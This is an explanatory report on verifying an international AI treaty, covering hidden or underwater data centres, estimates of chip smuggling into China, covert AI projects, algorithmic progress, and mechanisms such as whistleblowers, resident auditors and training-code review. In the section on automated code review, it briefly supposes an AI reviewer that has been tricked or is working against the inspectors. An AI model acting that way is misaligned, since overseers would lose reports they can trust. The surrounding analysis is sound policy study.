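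Infrared cameras detect heat instead, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Baker and colleagues include infrared images among the ways to find hidden data centres, especially when inspectors can follow up on the images. A data centre on the seabed would be difficult to find this way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one with 100,000 H100e, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts at a depth of about 35 metres. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so thinly that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies.

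Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the construction work. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site would need. The site would also need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix faulty connections by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore consider mines and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places. Owners can bring equipment to an industrial building in normal shipments, and staff coming and going attract no attention. Satellite images may also show nothing unusual if the work was finished before monitoring began.

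Electricity records can also help a verifier find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is enough to power about 75,000 H100e. The verifier also depends on electricity companies for the records, and a government that is hiding a site can withhold or falsify them. A site with its own generators would not appear in the records.

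An inspection can show what a building contains, but inspectors first need a reason to choose that building. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records for leads. Inspectors could also compare a declared data centre with its design documents to check for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

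### Why many small sites are a harder problem

Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could spread them over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would then draw about 6 megawatts, which is enough for 5,500 American homes and below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. Even if spreading the work made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to break the agreement could afford it. They think searching for data centres might be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they expect smaller ones to matter too.

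This is the main reason they prefer to track chips. They add that a search for data centres would be far too broad. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, more than 80% of their power goes to work other than AI, and some of them run governments' classified networks. Inspectors would be asking for access to sensitive buildings, most of which contain no AI chips. Epoch AI's results also support tracking chips. Its catalogue of large data centres covers 15% of the world's frontier chips, while its work on ownership covers 78%. This comparison somewhat favours chip tracking, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is.

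Scattering the chips also gives searchers more chances to find some of them. If each of the 20 sites independently has a 10% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To have a 90% chance of keeping all 20 secret, the violator would need to cut the risk at each site to about 0.5%. The risks at real sites would not be independent, because a disguise that works at one site will probably work at others. Finding one site also might not lead inspectors to the rest. Even so, a state that splits a project into small pieces has to keep more landlords, electricians and delivery drivers from noticing anything odd.

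Chip tracking has a different weakness, which is that the total is so large that even a small percentage error could leave many chips uncounted. An error of 1% in a count of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for two training runs like the one in the example. The best evidence so far on how large the error would be in practice comes from smuggling under American export controls.

### How many chips have got past export controls?

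The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

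For diversion, it added up the chips in known allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of this. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers (about 141,000 H100e) through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is some 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e. A treaty's inspectors would look for discrepancies like this, but they couldn't tell from a count where the missing chips went.

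Epoch AI then adjusted the figure downwards, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumed that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate. Finally, it divided the result by the share of smuggling that becomes known. Its median for this share is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the study gives the upper end as 60%.

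A simplified version of the calculation takes the midpoint of each range. This leaves about 191,000 H100e from the known cases, or 153,000 after the adjustment for accuracy. The total then depends on the detection rate as follows:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total reaching China |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 50% | 310,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

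Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e from diversion, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table covers nearly the same range with the known cases held constant, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for AI chips. Epoch AI based its median detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumed a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This is a reasonable guess, but the available evidence is too weak to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 80%.

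The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need the detection rate. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are much less certain. Epoch AI assumed roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year and allowed for even more during the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and the rest go directly to users. The median is about 700,000 H100e, and the interval is 230,000 to 2.3 million.

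Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one for diversion, and got a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI compute in China. Averaging random draws from the two estimates raised the median and narrowed the interval. The interval may be too narrow, because the two estimates share some evidence. Several brokers appear in both, and some chips seen on the Chinese market in 2025 may be the same ones described in the Supermicro indictment.

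Two other groups have published estimates, which Epoch AI compares with its own (90% intervals in brackets, all figures in H100e):

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS's estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

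CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI converted this to 103,000 H100e because some of the chips were older and weaker, while ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The three medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method for the resale estimate largely from CNAS. A single event can also change the medians substantially. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

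CNAS has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on a detection rate. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' reported stock implied around 100,000 H100s in total in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, and different sellers may list the same chips, so CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk estimates the total compute available to China at 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was almost the same. More than a third of the total, about 1 million H100e, is in other countries, and Chinese companies rent it over the internet. Under a treaty, these chips would appear in another state's declaration, and inspectors would need to know who was using them, which a list of locations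 alone would not show.

A reader commenting on the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The reader did not specify whether the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which would make it about 1.6 million H100e, or to the faster 8-bit kind, which would make it half that. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100e, so the official figure could roughly match the outside estimate or fall short by a million. A treaty would have to define its units precisely before anyone could call a declaration false.

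### Would a treaty leak more or less?

China does not help the United States enforce export controls, and selling restricted chips is legal there. The American enforcement budget has also been small, at $55 million a year. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from just three reported cases. A treaty signed by China would make the trade illegal there too and let inspectors visit buyers inside the country, so ordinary commercial smuggling ought to fall sharply. On this reasoning, 3% of the world's stock is a pessimistic forecast for a treaty.

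But a state that wanted to cheat would have options that smugglers lack. It could keep back chips that its own companies had made or bought legally, without moving anything across a border, and it could start before signing a treaty. Much of the evidence behind the resale estimate exists because sellers had to find customers, which a government supplying its own secret project would not need to do. The detection rate for smuggling could therefore overstate the chance of detecting a state programme, even if the treaty greatly reduced the number of chips that private smugglers moved.

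Smuggling could also make a government's first declaration incomplete even if it intends to comply. If private companies in China hold several hundred thousand smuggled H100e, the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and the owners may not want to come forward. An inspector who found an undeclared cluster would then have to work out whether the government had hidden it or had not known about it.

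### Forecasts for a treaty

Two groups that favour strict limits have estimated how many chips would escape them. A member of the team behind MIRI's draft treaty expects verifiers to find the vast majority of existing chips and, once monitoring is in place, effectively all new ones. The same researcher guesses that verifiers would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, for instance because owners hid chips before the agreement or pooled chips not designed for AI, but stresses that nobody knows. The number should then fall as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking, though how quickly chips wear out is also unknown.

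AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China diverts chips competently for a year before the 2029 deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The interval leaves about one chance in ten that the true figure is higher than 1.4%. Astral Codex Ten describes how the rest of the chips would be found. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. Its figure of 98.5% for the share located leaves 1.5% hidden, which is close to the top of *Plan A*'s range.

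The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median was 1.5 million when readers discussed the plan, but the written scenario uses about 500,000. One forecaster pointed out that the median doesn't allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later.

These numbers are much higher than MIRI's mostly because they are for a later date. If the world's stock is 20 million H100e, as in the estimates above, MIRI's guess is 0.05% to 2.5% of it, which more than covers Plan A's range. The two groups roughly agree on the share that could go undeclared, but the same share of a stock ten times as large is ten times as many chips. Anyone who expects about 1% to go undeclared therefore has a reason to want an agreement early. How far a project could get with so many chips also depends on its algorithms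 and on how much stronger the monitored projects have become in the meantime.

Neither range was measured, and recent smuggling gives some reason to think the top of Plan A's range is too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e into China in 2025 alone, about 2.4% of the world's stock. Even if every known allegation is true, about 380,000 of the H100e smuggled in 2024 and 2025, or nearly 2% of the stock, did not come to light. Plan A's forecasters assume much better enforcement than that. They also set a demanding standard of evidence, unambiguous proof, and a government could have strong suspicions long before it had that. Their estimate would be easier to believe if the United States had already shown that it could track the chips it exports. As first steps, CNAS's 2025 report proposed that exporters notify the government whenever a controlled chip changes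 hands, and that owners abroad periodically prove their chips are not in China.

### What does it mean to find nothing?

Suppose intelligence analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site. The country allows a search that would find such a site 70% of the time, and the search finds nothing. Either there is a site and the searchers missed it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or there is no site, which has a probability of 0.8. The chance that a site exists is now 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%.

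The search has cut the estimated risk by almost two thirds, which is valuable but does not clear the country. The result also depends on the initial estimate. An analyst who started at 50% would still be at 23% after the same search, so two governments can disagree in good faith about whether the same clean report is good enough.

How far an unsuccessful search should lower an analyst's estimate depends even more on what the searchers were able to find. They might realistically have a 70% chance of finding a site with 100,000 H100e. If the same search has only a 10% chance of finding a cluster of 1,000 and finds nothing, an analyst who put the chance that such a cluster exists at 20% should lower it only to 18%. A report that inspectors found no undeclared sites therefore means little unless it states the smallest site they could reliably have found.

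Repeating the search helps if the second attempt could succeed where the first failed. Two independent searches, each with a 70% chance of success, would reduce the original 20% risk to about 2% if both found nothing. But if the first search missed the site because it looked like a warehouse from above, another set of satellite photographs will probably miss it too, and the risk will stay close to 7%. Checking sales records or interviewing a former employee would add more, because the building's appearance would not affect either one.

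## How far could a hidden project get, and can research itself be checked?

AI Futures Project expects a covert project using undeclared chips to make slow progress. In *Plan A*'s scenario for 2029, roughly half of the 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have about one two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else uses for research.

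A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement found the resulting timetable baffling. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. Yet the covert project seems to need until about 2043 just to match the best human experts. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when declared projects have to publish their methods. AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. It also said the plan limits algorithmic progress partly because new algorithms could leak.

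In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team said their best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project develops AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. This estimate assumes that the project has about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitoring makes it very hard to use legally available expert-level AI for secret research. The team puts the chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by then at about 50%.

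The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors. One of them puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three. They think a project of this size would very likely be discovered anyway, but they are less sure of that.

Even a small share of a huge stock is a lot of compute. At half of peak speed, 500,000 H100e perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly 400 times the compute that went into GPT-4. They would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over an hour. A covert project's small share of compute is therefore good evidence that it would fall behind declared projects that keep growing, but much weaker evidence that it could not build something dangerous.

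This matters most in a long halt, when the declared projects make no progress. One of Plan A's authors imagined a halt in which a covert project with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient during the 2030s and by 2040 is a few years away from automating AI research. The author argued that the same project would gain little advantage over its rivals under Plan A. A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry answered that hidden chips probably break after about five years, and that spies would probably find the project. The critic added that even a very capable AI would need robots and factories to gain power, which outsiders would notice in a world that had few. The author thought the comparison could go either way. The critic's point about factories seems stronger than the one about chips, whose lifespan is unknown.

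Governments would also find it hard to judge how far a covert project had got. MIRI has discussed a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to show governments how far one could get. But this would mean doing some of the work the treaty forbids, and the researcher who described the idea has mixed feelings about it.

### How quickly a fixed limit loses force

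Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed cap, but how quickly is uncertain. The widely cited factor of three a year is at the low end of published estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists central estimates from 3 to 20, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. Its own guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence shoddy. One reason is that companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training, where much of the recent progress has taken place.

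If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at a fixed cap can achieve what would have taken *g*ᵗ times as much compute at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to divide the cap by *g*ᵗ. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP over five years. The last column shows how long 16 H100e, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would need to reach the lowered cap at half of peak speed. The same cluster would need four years to reach the original cap.

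| Efficiency gain per year | What a run at the old cap is worth after five years | Cap needed to stay equally strict | Time for 16 H100e to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 46 days |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 days |
| 10× | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 21 minutes |

If research brings a 10× gain each year, a cap on training compute becomes almost useless within five years, because nobody could monitor every cluster that can exceed the cap in 21 minutes. Even at 3×, verifiers would have to find far smaller clusters than they did at the start. But the table assumes that research continues at its recent pace, which MIRI's draft aims to prevent by restricting research.

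The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Plan A's forecast of a decade or more. A covert project with 30 times less compute than a leading company can make up the difference if its algorithms become 30 times more efficient. That takes about three years if efficiency triples each year, or a year and a half if it grows tenfold each year. The project could then train what the leading company could have trained on the day of the deal. This estimate favors the covert project by assuming that every improvement reaches it and works there. Even so, the forecast depends heavily on algorithmic progress slowing down.

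A critic in the discussion of Plan A doubts that regulation of this kind could slow progress more than twofold, and illustrates why with a story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems a little smarter than before. The American regulator, short of staff and busy with other complaints, takes months to raise the matter. By then European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. A twofold slowdown would double the times above to about six years and three years, still well short of a decade.

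Plan A would require companies to publish new algorithms, in the hope that they will then invest less in developing them. A commenter reported that Romeo Dean, one of its authors, accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, because publication could not be relied on to do it. That makes the critic's story about regulators more important.

Some of what the estimates count as algorithmic progress is better data. For example, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early demonstration, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the larger model's training compute. A covert project might train on the outputs of legal models, which Plan A allows to become as capable as top human experts. Monitoring how people use those models would make this harder, but many useful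 questions would presumably look innocent.

### How many chips does a new idea need?

If research itself needed many chips, controls on chips would slow it down. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing power research needs, using 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The innovations were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, an American and a Chinese model whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at half of peak speed could repeat them all in under three hours.

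Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About as many would have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be confirmed without a full training run. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

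MIRI's reading of these results is discouraging for its draft treaty. About two thirds of the innovations needed less hardware than 16 H100s, and about two thirds needed less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval for training runs. Even perfect chip controls alone would have prevented only about a third of them.

However, research needs more compute each year. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, so chip controls might then slow research more. They would still do little to slow a covert project with 500,000 H100e, which could run 500 experiments of that size at once, but they would be a much bigger obstacle for a university laboratory.

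Barnett's figures also leave out most failed experiments, because researchers rarely publish them, and finding a good idea takes more compute than demonstrating it. Many of the original papers did not test their ideas at large scale, and the data cover neither post-training nor the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that need less compute. Some of these errors make the figures too low and others make them too high, and nobody has measured their size.

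Testing at scale may be the real bottleneck. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some innovations also become more valuable as training runs grow, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these compute-dependent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, even though DeepSeek-V3's final training run used weaker chips and took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

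MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has the most direct evidence. The researchers measured how much compute different innovations save at different scales. Most gave small savings that did not grow with scale and together came to less than a factor of 10. Replacing the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the modern transformer saved a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The combined saving exceeds a factor of 20,000 when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, and most of it comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Epoch AI's essay warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

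If this is right, a small group with a good idea and few chips would gain much less from the idea than a large company would. The protection is weaker against a state. A project with 500,000 H100e reaches 10²³ FLOP in about seven minutes, so it could benefit from every innovation that helps at that scale and would miss only those that help only at the much larger scale of the declared projects.

### Leaked ideas and stored-up compute

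In AI Futures Project's scenario, a company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Companies must publish their research, so everyone soon knows about the breakthrough, which the scenario calls a "huge gift" to any covert project. Governments can forbid declared companies to use the method, but a covert project could use it at once.

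That is why the plan relies mainly on adding chips to make AI more capable, since chips can't leak in the same way. A new trick that helps everyone equally doesn't close the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute still has a tenth afterwards. A covert project catches up only if the trick helps it more than it helps the others, for example because the others have promised not to use it.

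A commenter raised a more extreme possibility, that a covert project might discover a completely new design, perhaps modelled on the brain, that needs very little compute. One of the plan's authors replied that sudden improvements that work on so little hardware have been rare, and researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The author would worry more if Plan A made it much easier to search for such a design, which progress in neuroscience might do. This is a fair argument from experience, but that experience is of human researchers, and the plan lasts for a decade in which AI matches the best of them.

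*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how adding chips creates its own danger by making a possible intelligence explosion faster. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A breakout would therefore be 25 (5²) times as fast in 2033 as it would be without the extra chips, and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also immediately use all the published methods that the deal had banned.

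Such a breakout would use chips at declared sites, so it would not stay hidden for long, but a check that takes several days might be too slow. Forethought leans towards starting instead with a fixed stock of chips and slow, controlled progress in software. But software leaks to covert projects, so Forethought suggests tighter security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on the chips that a covert project is likely to have. It is unsure which approach is safer, but argues that governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

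Treaty designers therefore have to choose between progress through chips and progress through algorithms. Progress through chips leaves covert projects further behind but shortens the warning time if a major party breaks out of the treaty. Progress through algorithms does the reverse. Which is better depends partly on how many chips are hidden, and nobody knows that number well.

### When AI does the research

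Human experts are scarce, which helps verification. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and one of its researchers guesses that without the top 500 people, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people, but not of copies of an AI system that does the same work, especially if it runs on a few chips.

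A covert project that obtained such a system, for example by stealing it before an agreement, would need fewer recruits, so there would be fewer people who might reveal it. It would still need chips to run the AI researchers and test their ideas. Whether their work leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much efficiency improves with more research. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* include values above and below 1.

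According to Epoch AI's essay, an explosion is more likely if algorithms are improving by 10× a year rather than 3×, because each unit of research has then achieved more than earlier estimates assumed. It is less likely if much of the measured gain came from larger training runs, because research effort then deserves less of the credit. The writer now thinks an explosion less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance that automation would bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within one year. If larger training runs are essential, the shortage of compute would hold back a covert project more than anyone else, though the shortage would have less effect if better data can replace larger runs.

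MIRI treats the automation of AI research as a main reason to reach an agreement early, before AI that can do this research exists and has spread. Its draft agreement would also try to prevent such AI from spreading. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. However, nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because it may have abilities that testers failed to bring out.

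### Who would break a ban on research, and who would notice?

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, surveys how governments could check a ban on research. The paper does not settle which research a treaty should forbid. It starts from three kinds of violator:

- a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres
- an established, generally law-abiding organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that the verifier already knows
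- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act out of conviction and would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and sorts them into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, records that inspectors can request |
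| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, screening of what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Keeping research-capable AI, algorithms and data away from violators |

Within each group, Scher ranks the mechanisms by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering rank first for covert projects. Governments already know how to use both, and neither requires new technology or the violator's cooperation. Informants and intercepted messages can also supply the addresses that inspectors with search warrants need and the names of people to interview.

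Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, rentals of AI chips, and researchers who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. They could also read published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its nuclear work, though this mainly catches people who are not trying hard to hide. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint, and research can get by with few of them. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help.

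A ban would also reduce research before anyone checked compliance, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though this is speculative and depends on credible enforcement. A government that secretly ordered its own researchers to continue could remove much of this deterrent by promising them protection.

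### Paying and protecting informants

A whistleblower scheme needs a secure, preferably anonymous channel and a good reason to use it. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. It pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, and protects informants from retaliation. For informants in another country, Scher suggests asylum that also covers their families. Otherwise, a government could easily keep employees silent by threatening relatives left behind.

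The payment scheme would need to change for a treaty, because a government with a secret project is unlikely to pay the fine that would fund the informant's reward. Member states could fund the rewards in advance instead. They would also need to check reports before acting on them, since large rewards attract false claims and a hostile government could send false informants to discredit the scheme.

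Potential informants must also know that the work is forbidden. Scher recommends training researchers and having national leaders state publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. CIA director James Schlesinger set a precedent in 1973 when he ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

Relying on insiders to report a hidden project works better when more people know about it. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 insiders it is 18%, rising to 63% over five years, which may be too late. Real insiders don't decide independently, since a project can select loyal people and frighten all of them at once. Informants have exposed weapons programmes before, but those programmes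 needed large human workforces. Automation would reduce the number of insiders and so weaken this method, which Scher ranks first.

### Auditors who stay

Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside organisations that the verifier already knows about. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In MIRI's example, OpenAI no longer develops new models and only builds products with existing ones. The United States and China would each place a few auditors there, with enough access to confirm that staff were working on products and not on smarter AI.

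An auditor who is on site every day can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a team whose stated project doesn't explain how many chips it uses. The organisation could also keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and employees from five or more divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent violator, but they take little effort and create a legal risk for anyone who signs a false one.

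A nuclear inspector's job is easier in one respect, because a reactor is a large machine and its permitted operation is well defined. At an AI company, a forbidden experiment and a permitted one may differ by a few lines of code, and a few auditors can't read everything that thousands of employees write. Scher therefore ranks automated code review above resident auditors. An AI system would search code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system had access to all the relevant code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not working against them.

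Auditors also take home what they learn. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter wanted American and Chinese officials constantly in each other's laboratories, with severe penalties for spreading what they learned. Another replied that if a laboratory then discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would have it and each could secretly run it. The auditors would have found the research, but the treaty would then be harder to verify. Automated review that reports only violations reduces this problem, though people still have to investigate the alarms.

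### Reading the training code

The third approach focuses on when a violator tries to use a forbidden discovery. A covert group with a small cluster might develop a better algorithm in secret, but it would need far more chips to train a powerful model using that algorithm. If most large clusters are declared, the group may be tempted to use one of them under a false description.

Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to submit the full code to inspectors. The inspectors would compare it, probably automatically, with a list of approved methods that at first contained all the major known ones. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, but it could also be an honest improvement or a known method written in an unusual way, so the inspectors would investigate where it came from. The check also depends on workload verification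 to confirm that the chips run the submitted code.

This would stop covert groups from testing new methods at scale on other people's chips, and Scher considers it especially valuable. It is much less useful against the project that Plan A assumes. A state with 500,000 H100e of its own could perform 10²² FLOP in about 40 seconds, so it would not need a monitored cluster. The approach therefore works best against companies, small groups, and states that have hidden only a few thousand chips.

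Improvements to training data would be harder to detect than improvements to algorithms. An inspector may see that a company has changed its training data but be unable to tell whether the change breaks the rules. Scher suggests simple rules, such as a limit on AI-written text in training data, but the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

Total openness would remove many of these difficulties for declared projects. In an essay on Plan A in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that if outsiders could see all of a company's code and experiments, checking whether it followed an agreed practice would be almost trivial. Researchers at rival companies, who know the subject best, could point out violations as they happened. But the writer thinks this openness would be very hard to achieve, because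 the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. Such openness also would not reveal anything about a project that publishes nothing.

### Hidden data centres and the risk of overreach

Scher concludes that data centres unknown to the verifier are the hardest problem. Violators could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that think up new ones. At the moment a covert project usually needs human experts as well as chips, so inspectors can look for either. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only the chips and a copy of the AI. A cluster of eight H100s would have been enough to develop half of the innovations Barnett studied, and it is too small for any known method to find reliably.

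Scher remains uncertain how easily governments could verify a research ban. The known mechanisms could make it hard for large companies to cheat and risky for states to employ many people in secret. They offer much less protection against a small, loyal team with capable AI and a few thousand hidden chips. A treaty could tolerate such a team for longer if advances require large training runs, so evidence on whether they do is unusually important for policy.

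Trying to close the remaining gaps could do serious harm. Scher warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by misapplying them. Some of the 28 mechanisms would put monitoring software on researchers' computers, keep researchers in secure rooms without their own devices, or require official approval before they publish, while whistleblower channels are much less intrusive.

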